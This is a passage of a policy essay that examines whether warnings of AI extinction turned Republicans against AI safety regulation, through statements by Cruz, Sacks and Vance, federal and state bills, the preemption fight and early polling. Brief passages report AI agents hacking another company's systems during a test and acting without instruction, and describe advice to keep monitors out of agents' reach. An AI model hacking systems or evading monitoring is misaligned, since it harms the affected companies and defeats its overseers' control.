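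The Associated Press focused on the rebuke to Europe and the American refusal to sign the summit's declaration, which more than 60 countries, including China, had accepted. The signatories promised to make AI "inclusive" and "sustainable" and to protect gender equality and linguistic diversity. The administration had ordered AI free of "engineered social agendas" three weeks earlier, so it could have refused because of those promises alone.

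### The platform and Trump's first order on AI

The platform Republicans adopted in July 2024 has two sentences on AI, in its chapter on the economy (Republican Party (2024)). The first opposes Biden's executive order on AI and its "Radical Leftwing ideas", and the second promises AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

Trump used the phrase "human flourishing" again in his January 2025 executive order on AI. Fortune linked the order to complaints by Elon Musk, then a Trump adviser, about "woke AI" with liberal biases. ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarizes the order as applying mainly to the government and less to companies. Neither the platform nor the order mentions extinction.

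In Nextgov/FCW's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, Adam Thierer of R Street blamed the order for the partisan split. He said that by acting alone, Biden had "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed a bipartisan push for legislation "which had been growing until then".

If Thierer has the timing right, it counts against blaming extinction framing. The extinction statement had been public for five months when Biden signed his order, and if the framing were the cause, Republicans should have been backing away from legislation during those months. Thierer opposes heavy regulation and has an obvious reason to blame Biden. But he has no obvious reason to spare the people who warn of extinction, and his own institute readily criticised them after Paris.

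### Cruz and the "murderous robot"

Cruz offers the best evidence for the other side. In September 2023, as the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, he submitted a statement for a hearing on transparency in AI. He complained that it was impossible to read the news without encountering "Terminator-style fearmongering" about AI building weapons of mass destruction or becoming sentient and destroying humans. He said AI was computer code, "not a murderous robot". The text is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives*.

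That was less than four months after the extinction statement and several weeks before Biden's order, so the order cannot explain it. Cruz also said that the Biden administration and some members of Congress had "embraced doomsday AI scenarios" to justify licences, a new agency to police computer code, and compulsory impact reviews like those that federal environmental law requires. Fear, he said, had made people lower their guard and accept "so-called 'guardrails'".

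Cruz's statement is close to solution aversion. He spent more of it on what the remedies would do to start-ups than on why the danger was unreal, and he had long disliked such remedies. He said he had been warning since 2016, when he held what he called the first congressional hearing on AI, about losing AI leadership to China. He wanted Congress to treat AI as it had treated the internet in the 1990s, by mostly leaving it alone.

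Cruz also responded to milder warnings from his colleagues about misinformation, discrimination and security. He agreed that these were challenges, but found it hard to see them as existential risks "or even worthy of new regulation". He ridiculed the extinction message, but little in his statement suggests that a different message from advocates would have changed his answer.

His office attached comments from three think tanks, including the libertarian Cato Institute. Cato objected to broad regulation of a general-purpose technology and wanted rules to target specific harms that were "certain or highly likely to be catastrophic or irreversible". Anyone who holds this free-market view has to take a warning of extinction seriously if there is good evidence for it. Cato would dispute how likely extinction is and whether a general licence is the right response.

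By July 2024 Cruz was also blaming wealthy AI entrepreneurs for spreading the fear. In remarks published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he said they first exaggerate how powerful and dangerous their inventions are, although the existential dangers are "all theoretical". He said their companies then place former employees in Congress and the executive branch, where they write bills on responsible AI, and finally applaud a new bureaucracy that will protect the public from disinformation, bias, climate change and even "the entire annihilation of the human race".

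Cruz called this regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage, usually against smaller competitors. He mocked the idea that officials and big companies had to protect "us rubes and plebes", and his office's summary blamed "Big Tech and the Radical Left". Extinction talk is part of all three charges here, but it comes last in a list that starts with disinformation and bias, and Cruz treated the whole list as a pretext. He made an exception for cybersecurity weaknesses and fake sexual images of real people, which he considered real problems with narrow solutions.

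As committee chair in 2025, Cruz concentrated on Europe and China. Opening a hearing on 8 May, he contrasted American freedom with Europe's "command-and-control policies" and said that Biden's order had "cast AI as dangerous and opaque" and laid the groundwork for audits and risk assessments (The Daily Northwestern (2025)). His objection was to treating AI as dangerous at all, so it applies to the fear of a biased hiring program as well as the fear of extinction. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised him the same day for preferring freedom and innovation to "heavy-handed regulation".

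Cruz uses frightening language himself, so he does not seem to object to apocalyptic warnings as such. After the hearing he said that losing the AI race to China would be "catastrophic", as Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* reported. In an article promoting his SANDBOX Act, a bill to let companies test AI without some existing federal rules, he asked readers to trust Americans' ingenuity over "power-hungry bureaucrats or Chinese communist tyrants".

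### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto "czar" in 2025, attacked the extinction message more often than anyone else in the Trump administration. At first he mostly argued that the pessimists' forecasts had been wrong. "Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote in August 2025, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Pessimists had feared that a single model would pull ahead of all the others. Sacks pointed out that five large American companies were competing closely, though he added that this could change. Close competition is evidence against a monopoly, but it does little to reassure someone who fears that several companies might each build a system they cannot control.

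In October, Sacks questioned Anthropic's motives. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported for Bloomberg. Semafor's technology editor understood the main charge to be that talk of AI safety was only a commercial tactic, and thought this charge was convenient for people who want AI to move faster (Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

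A public admission of fear set off this attack, so it supports the claim about extinction framing better than anything in Vance's speech does. But Sacks was complaining about the harm done by state laws, and Anthropic would probably have annoyed him even if it had supported the same laws to protect children or consumers.

*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes the November 2025 post by Sacks that the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" comes from. Sacks argued that effective altruist billionaires had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI with "propaganda money". He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. By her count, a few donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. She named Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin,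 the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and said that Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy was by far the largest source.

As evidence of the effect, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States. We can learn almost nothing about American donors from that gap, because the two countries differ in so many other ways. The billion dollars also includes money for research, so it is a poor measure of propaganda. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks.

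Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a better objection to Sacks. He told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Later research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, supports him. The public ranked existential risk lowest among the concerns the foundation asked about, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Besides, until recently the donors had paid mainly to persuade elite institutions rather than the public.

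Sacks's theory also conflicts with the claim that extinction talk cost AI safety its support. He attacked the doomers because he thought, perhaps wrongly, that they were winning over the public. People who blame extinction framing think it drove the public, or at least Republicans, away.

Sacks treated warnings about job losses, like those about extinction, as doomer messages if the wrong people spread them. In another post in 2025, he warned Republicans that Barack Obama's sharing of predictions about AI job losses was "part of an influence operation". He said the organisers were effective altruist billionaires with a long record of funding left-wing causes, who wanted global control of AI.

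Sacks's argument had changed little by 2026. In January he warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune (2026)). By April he had left the czar's job and founded a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Other super PACs, with money from Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with Trump, had adopted the word "doomers" and accused safety advocates of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. In August, on the *All-In* podcast, Sacks argued that proposed AI rules would protect established companies and might hand the lead to China, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026). In Paris, Vance had said much the same about rules protecting established companies.

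### The reasons, sorted

The table sorts the statements under the left-wing, regulatory and elitist charges, and separates attacks on extinction talk from attacks on anything else.

| Statement | Left-wing | Regulatory | Elitist | Attacks extinction talk itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz, September 2023 | Little, beyond blaming Biden's administration | Licences, a new agency, impact reviews | No | Yes, as "Terminator-style fearmongering" |
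| Republican platform, July 2024 | "Radical Leftwing ideas" | Biden's order hinders innovation | No | No |
| Cruz, July 2024 | "Radical Left" working with Big Tech | Broad rules that help China | Companies place their people in government and talk down to the public | Yes, as theoretical and absurd |
| Trump's order, January 2025 | Ideological bias, social agendas | Barriers to American leadership | No | No |
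| Vance, February 2025 | Biased image generators, censorship | European law, overregulation | Dominant companies that want protection | No, only "hand-wringing about safety" |
| Cruz, 2025 | Little | European rules, Biden's audits | Big Tech's lawyers and lobbyists | Indirectly, in the complaint that Biden "cast AI as dangerous" |
| Sacks, 2025 to August 2026 | Donors who fund left-wing causes | State laws that hurt start-ups | Billionaires and Anthropic | Yes, as wrong and as propaganda |

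Only the complaint about regulation appears in every row. Only Cruz and Sacks attack extinction talk directly, and both describe it as a way to get regulation passed. Complaints about "woke" AI are separate from extinction talk, since they appear in the platform, the order and Vance's speech, none of which mentions extinction. Criticism of the funders comes mainly from Sacks.

Cruz had more influence over AI bills than any other legislator, but he was one senator with firm free-market views, so his statements are weak evidence of what the many Republicans in Congress with no settled opinion thought. In the administration, Trump ignored the extinction message in his order and Vance ignored it in his speech, while Sacks, who came from venture capital and spoke constantly about start-ups, brought it up often.

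### Republicans who said they were afraid

Other Republicans used alarming language about AI in the same years, and some of them also opposed regulating it. In May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Josh Hawley asked at a Senate hearing with Altman whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Trump told Fox Business in February 2024 that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". He was thinking mostly of faked videos, including one in which he seemed to endorse a product, so the remark doesn't show that he believed AI could cause human extinction. Five months later he ran on a platform that promised to repeal Biden's order.

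Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck went further and endorsed a declaration on AI that Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, also supported. One of its headings was "Keeping Humans In Charge". The Philadelphia Inquirer cautions that such allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

Some of the movement's harshest critics agreed with part of its case. In mid-2025 the hosts of *All-In*, including Sacks, repeatedly agreed that AI posed an existential risk while attacking the people who warned about it, although at times they seemed to mean the risk to jobs. Cruz told audiences at two conferences that the country had to accelerate AI and manage its risks, and his office used "We must do both" as a headline.

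Three months after Paris, Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters that in one version ends with AI killing nearly everyone, and he did not mock it. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. That objection would apply equally to a pause meant to protect workers or children, so it doesn't depend on how the danger is described. An advocate could answer it only by showing how China would be made to stop too.

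## Which AI bills and orders Republicans backed, by the danger they named

Sponsoring a bill commits politicians to more than talking about a danger does, because they have to defend a particular remedy to donors, party leaders and sometimes the White House. Since January 2025 Republicans have sponsored AI bills about children, jobs, China and loss of human control. If extinction framing had put the party off, the bills about loss of control should have done much worse than the others. They have done somewhat worse, but they would also place heavier demands on AI companies, and that alone could explain the difference.

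### Children

Ted Cruz, who in 2023 ridiculed fears of a "murderous robot", was the lead Republican sponsor of the Take It Down Act. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's complaint. It places almost no requirements on the companies that build AI models. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Donald Trump signed it in May 2025. Melania Trump had endorsed it. In Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, a campaigner for AI safeguards calls legislation of this kind "pretty unobjectionably good".

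The main federal bill on chatbots, the GUARD Act, would require much more. Josh Hawley introduced it in October 2025, and Katie Britt of Alabama is another lead Republican sponsor. The bill would forbid minors to use AI companions, which are chatbots designed to replicate human relationships, and require companies to verify the ages of all chatbot users. It would also let prosecutors charge companies whose chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves.

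The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0 at the end of April 2026, as Medill, a university news service, reported. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the vote, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026)). Britt asked the leaders of both parties to move it quickly through the full Senate (Senator Britt's office, *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026)). It still wasn't law in September, when NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that no federal law governed AI systems or the companies developing them.

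Other Republicans wrote their own versions. John Curtis of Utah introduced the SAFE KIDS Act with the Democrat Adam Schiff in June 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). In July Jon Husted of Ohio and the Democrat Andy Kim proposed parental safeguards and a ban on chatbots that encourage self-harm or romance with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)). In August a Senate committee approved four measures on children's online safety, some of them covering chatbots. This put the committee at odds with the House, which had already passed a package that several senators called "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). By then few in Congress disputed the danger to children, but the two chambers disagreed on how much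 to demand of companies.

Republican states also acted. In June 2025, Texas adopted a law that bans, among other things, building AI intended to encourage self-harm or produce sexual images of children. Its attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in October 2026, alleging they failed to disclose risks to users, including children (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026)). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed requiring app stores to determine users' ages and link minors to a parent's account (Blank Rome, *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026)).

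Counting these laws would overstate how much states imposed on the industry. NPR found that technology companies had helped draft many state chatbot bills, and that some of those enacted in 2026 would exempt the majority of the most popular chatbots. Republican-led Iowa was among the states that considered bills modelled on a 2025 California law that consumer advocates see as friendly to industry.

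Even so, opponents of these bills complained about cost and panic. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety could leave companies with a confusing patchwork of rules. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) also told policymakers to avoid "moral panic". Advocates who emphasize children's safety therefore still face a mild version of the fearmongering charge that Cruz and David Sacks made against people who warn of extinction.

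### Jobs and electricity bills

The best-known Republican measure on jobs is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department how many people they had laid off because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled for the same reason. The bill would not prevent layoffs, and it would cost companies little. Although job loss is a familiar danger and the proposed remedy was light, the bill had not become law by September 2026 either.

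Republicans moved much faster on the price of electricity, which voters had begun to blame on data centres. The Ratepayer Protection Act would ask state regulators to consider making companies pay for the new power infrastructure their data centres need. Republicans called it protection for consumers, and the House passed it 417 to 3 shortly before the midterms. It failed in the Senate, with 57 of the 60 votes it needed, because most Democrats objected that nobody would have to comply. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, told reporters that "they want it optional, which means zero" (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). When a Democrat offered his own bill, a Republican senator objected.

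### China and national security

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. He directed the center to study "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems. By October 2026 the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

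That month it published ten voluntary practices for AI developers together with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. The practices deal with AI agents that take significant actions without instruction. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the agencies urged developers to limit agents' access to tools and networks, and to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. The administration had dropped the word "safety", but it was now giving advice on a form of loss of control and presenting it as security.

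Chip exports divided Republicans more sharply. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, later released licensing records showing that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. They had approved 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD had delivered none of the approved chips by that date, and that Nvidia later said it had stopped sending H200s to China.

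Mast had introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose latest version would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The Chip Security Act, whose Senate sponsor is the Republican Tom Cotton, would require mechanisms for checking where exported chips end up. On 1 December 2026 supporters were still trying to attach provisions from these and two other bills to the annual defence bill. Speaker Mike Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had both voiced support for chip restrictions.

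Johnson had also said that Congress would not regulate AI because it did not want to "lose the edge to China". Nolan Higdon quotes him in a Random Lengths News opinion piece that treats the administration's talk about China as insincere. Johnson's two positions are consistent, though. Someone who cares mainly about staying ahead will want a ban on chip exports, because it slows China without restricting American developers. The same person will resist a rule that holds back American models until they pass a test, because it slows only the United States unless China has the same rule.

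Security testing is compatible with staying ahead of China until it delays releases. An advocate who emphasizes competition with China can therefore win support for export controls and some testing, but weakens the case for any proposal to slow down, because they have already agreed that staying ahead matters most.

Nvidia and its allies in the administration defended the chip sales as a way to compete with China, arguing that Chinese developers should depend on American chips rather than Huawei's. Mast and Trump could therefore both invoke China while disagreeing about whether to sell it chips. Higdon thinks the real motive for the sales was money and points to Trump's Nvidia stock, but he doesn't show that the stock influenced the decision.

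### Loss of control

Hawley also offered the fullest Republican response to the danger of runaway AI. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The bill lists loss of control among the dangers officials would test for. Developers of the most advanced models would have to submit them for evaluation, and could not release a model without taking part. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

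*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the bill had not received a vote a year later and that its sponsors were pushing for one again. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, and AI researchers had publicly warned about the dangers of their own products. Hawley and Blumenthal argued in a letter to congressional leaders that the hacking had removed "lingering doubts" about the harm such agents could do. Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before its election recess and said Congress should not "smother American innovation", while Trump dismissed the danger itself.

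John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler measure, a bill requiring every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, which the company would be in charge of using. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for prescribing drugs, according to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026). Paul offered instead to create a bipartisan committee on the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy refused because another study could mean further delay.

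Solution aversion predicts that Paul's dislike of the mandate would lead him to play down the danger, but he proposed to study it. A second Republican objection stopped a safety bill by Warner at the end of September (Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Neither episode shows how most Republican senators would have voted.

In the House, Nathaniel Moran of Texas joined the Democrat Ted Lieu on a kill-switch bill. The bill, unveiled in July after the OpenAI hack, would have let the government itself shut down or restrict a risky model, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. In November Moran became a co-chair of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which had more than two dozen members from both parties.

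Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, worked on a broader law with the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026), their June 2026 draft would have made developers publish plans for preventing catastrophes and submit to independent audits. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Biden's 2023 order used the same figure as its general threshold, so at least one influential House Republican was willing to include part of Biden's policy in his own bill.

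Cruz's position changed the most. By September 2026 he was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, over a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block the release of unsafe models. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Cruz described the dangers as biological and nuclear. A power to block models is close to the licensing he had condemned in 2023. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, as he had wanted for more than a year.

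The negotiators disagreed over who would run the tests, and the talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) he was frustrated that any committee vote would now have to wait until after the election.

Hawley perhaps shows most clearly what some populist Republicans dislike about extinction talk. At a hearing on 30 September, he said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported that he wanted to discuss how to hold companies accountable "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world". He objected that executives were calling their products uncontrollable while seeking an antitrust exemption and a role in writing the rules.

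The following week Hawley announced a bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy under which developers could face criminal charges if they failed to build reasonable safeguards into agents they knew could hack (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). So he was still interested in regulation, though he had grown impatient with the extinction message.

### The fight over the ten-year moratorium

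Republicans' biggest fight over AI legislation in 2025 was about whether states could regulate AI at all. The House added a moratorium to Trump's budget bill, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", that would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 to 214, before most opponents of the moratorium had noticed it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she hadn't known it was there and would have voted no if she had. She called it "a violation of state rights" and said nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years.

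In the Senate, a budget bill can pass without Democratic votes, but its provisions have to concern the budget. So Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Meanwhile, opposition was growing in the states. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote an open letter against the moratorium because she feared it would undo laws Texas had just passed to protect children. She told Woolf that she wanted light regulation and did not want to "beta-test on our kids".

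Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders. The governors endorsed Trump's aim of American dominance in AI but refused to give up "states' powers to protect our citizens". Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also broke with their party's leaders on the moratorium.

Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. It would have cut the moratorium to five years and made limited exemptions, including for some state laws on children's safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn withdrew her support after Steve Bannon and others contacted her office in outrage. She said the text could let big technology companies go on exploiting children, creators and conservatives. She and the Democrat Maria Cantwell offered an amendment to remove the moratorium.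 The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 in the early hours of 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

The lopsided result is weaker evidence of Republican convictions than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove the provision he had spent weeks defending. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who followed the fight, told Woolf that by then everyone had realised the moratorium didn't have enough votes to survive. It is unknown how many Republicans would have opposed it in a close vote, but there were enough to defeat it.

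The winning arguments against the moratorium were about states' rights, children and distrust of large technology companies. These Republicans said little about fear of extinction, although Greene's remark about AI in ten years comes close. Supporters of the moratorium cited the race with China, but failed to persuade even governors who wanted to win it. Advocates of frontier safety laws still benefited from the moratorium's defeat, because it would have stopped states from enforcing those laws too.

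### Preemption without Congress

After preemption failed in the Senate, Trump pursued it by executive order. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Trump asked advisers to draft a national law that would leave state protections for children in place. In March 2026 the White House released a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

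In July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal rules could override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. The administration could therefore put pressure on states without winning a case.

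It also put pressure on Republicans. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, proposed a bill on companies whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. Its strictest rules were for companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. These would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and, if minors were likely to use their chatbots in large numbers, publish child-protection plans. The bill would also have given legal protection to employees who reported problems. A Utah House committee approved it without dissent.

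On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The letter did not obviously hurt Fiefia with Republican voters, who in June chose him over a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. He plans to reintroduce the bill (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

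By December 2026, Congress had not passed a preemption law. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but leave them free to protect minors. In June, 203 state legislators, including Fiefia, signed a letter against a three-year freeze in the earlier draft. Trahan was rewriting the act so that stricter state laws would survive, but Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

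The industry still argued for preemption largely on cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association claimed that one national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that sum is tax revenue expected from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

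### The danger or the remedy?

The bills about children got further than those about loss of control. But the bills also proposed different remedies for different dangers, so the table lists what each measure would have companies do next to the danger its sponsors named.

| Measure | Danger named | What it asks of companies | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Fake sexual images | Websites remove them within 48 hours | Law since May 2025 |
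| GUARD Act | Harm to children | Age checks, no companions for minors, criminal penalties | 22 to 0 in a Senate committee |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Layoffs | Reports to the Labor Department | Introduced |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Electricity bills | Nothing compulsory | 417 to 3 in the House, three votes short in the Senate |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | China | No sales of the most advanced chips to China | Proposed for the defence bill |
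| Utah's HB 286 | Catastrophes and harm to children | Published plans, incident reports | Approved by a state House committee, died in the state Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophes | Published plans, audits, incident reports | Introduced, under revision |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's draft | Biological and nuclear threats | Duty of care, possible ban on a model's release | Talks stalled |
| Kennedy's kill-switch bill | Loss of control | A way to shut down each model | Stopped by one Republican |
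| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Loss of control | Compulsory federal testing | No vote by mid-September 2026 |
| Federal practices of October 2026 | Agents acting without instructions | Nothing compulsory | Published |

Two deepfake bills addressed similar dangers with different remedies. Cruz sponsored the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove sexual images. On 30 September 2026 he blocked a bill by Blackburn that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because Blackburn's bill covered more than sexual images and the two senators had long quarrelled over AI regulation. Still, Cruz would not accept a wave of lawsuits, even though the bill had a Republican sponsor and addressed a danger with sympathetic victims.

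Fiefia's bill supports the same conclusion. It combined duties about catastrophic risk with protection for children, and the White House opposed all of it. Trump's officials did publish advice about agents escaping their instructions, a subject much closer to the extinction message, but companies were free to ignore it. In September they also preferred a voluntary accord to new law. For the administration, at least, whether a measure was compulsory seems to have mattered more than which danger it addressed.

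The cost to companies doesn't fully explain which measures Republicans backed, however. The GUARD Act contains outright bans and criminal penalties, and every Republican on the Judiciary Committee voted for it. The chip bills would lose Nvidia a lot of business, and Johnson was willing to consider them. Florida's Republican government even sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Republicans will sometimes impose heavy burdens on technology companies, and they seem more willing to when the danger involves children or China. But the GUARD Act applies to one kind of chatbot and the chip bills to sales to one country, while a testing rule would affect every release by the leading AI companies.

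The clearest test of whether the stated danger mattered would be two bills that named different dangers but proposed the same remedy. The closest pair is Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Risk Evaluation Act and the draft by Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune, though their remedies differ. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would keep a model off the market only if its developer did not take part in the testing programme or supply the information requested, whereas Cruz's draft would let the government block a model it judged unsafe. Hawley and Blumenthal named loss of control, and their bill did not get a vote. Cruz named biological and nuclear threats, and Thune, the majority leader, worked with him on the draft even though it gave the government more power over releases. That is some evidence that Republican leaders preferred familiar-sounding dangers. But Cruz's draft also offered the industry relief from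 state laws, which Hawley had fought to keep.

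## What Republican voters told pollsters

Republican politicians seemed more comfortable with bills about children or China than about losing control of AI, but their voters may have felt differently. If warnings of extinction turned Republican voters against AI safety policy, their fear of AI or their support for regulating it should have dropped after May 2023. Few pollsters have repeated a question word for word since then, so small differences between polls mean little.

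### Republicans started out at least as worried

In May 2023, before the Center for AI Safety published its statement, Reuters and Ipsos found that 70 percent of Trump's voters were concerned about AI, compared with 60 percent of Biden's, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Among evangelical Christians, 32 percent strongly agreed that AI threatens civilisation, compared with 24 percent of other Christians.

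Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the effective altruism movement, asked 2,503 Americans on 2 and 3 June 2023 whether they agreed with the extinction statement, which had come out days earlier (Elsey and Moss 2023). About 59 percent agreed, and a common reason for disagreeing was that other problems deserved priority.

In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a new advocacy group, hired YouGov to survey 1,001 voters. *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reported that 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Voters supported a federal AI regulator by more than three to one, and Republicans did so by two to one. The group chose the questions, and people can easily agree that something "could eventually" happen. But Reuters and Ipsos, which weren't campaigning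 for anything, also found Republicans at least as worried as Democrats.

AI Impacts, a research group, reviewed that year's polls and concluded that Democrats were more optimistic about AI and that the two parties supported regulation to a similar degree. Even then, the party gap depended partly on the policy proposed. Early polling found no gap on pausing AI research, but Democrats were more favourable than Republicans to a federal regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration.

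Party mattered more among local officials. Researchers surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, and a majority supported government oversight of AI. Democrats supported regulation more strongly and consistently than Republicans did. That gap already existed in 2022, so the extinction statement can't have created it. Republican officials moved towards majority support between the two surveys, in the period when AI's dangers first got wide attention. These officials don't vote on federal bills, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so their views may not have been firm.

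### A gap opens over regulation

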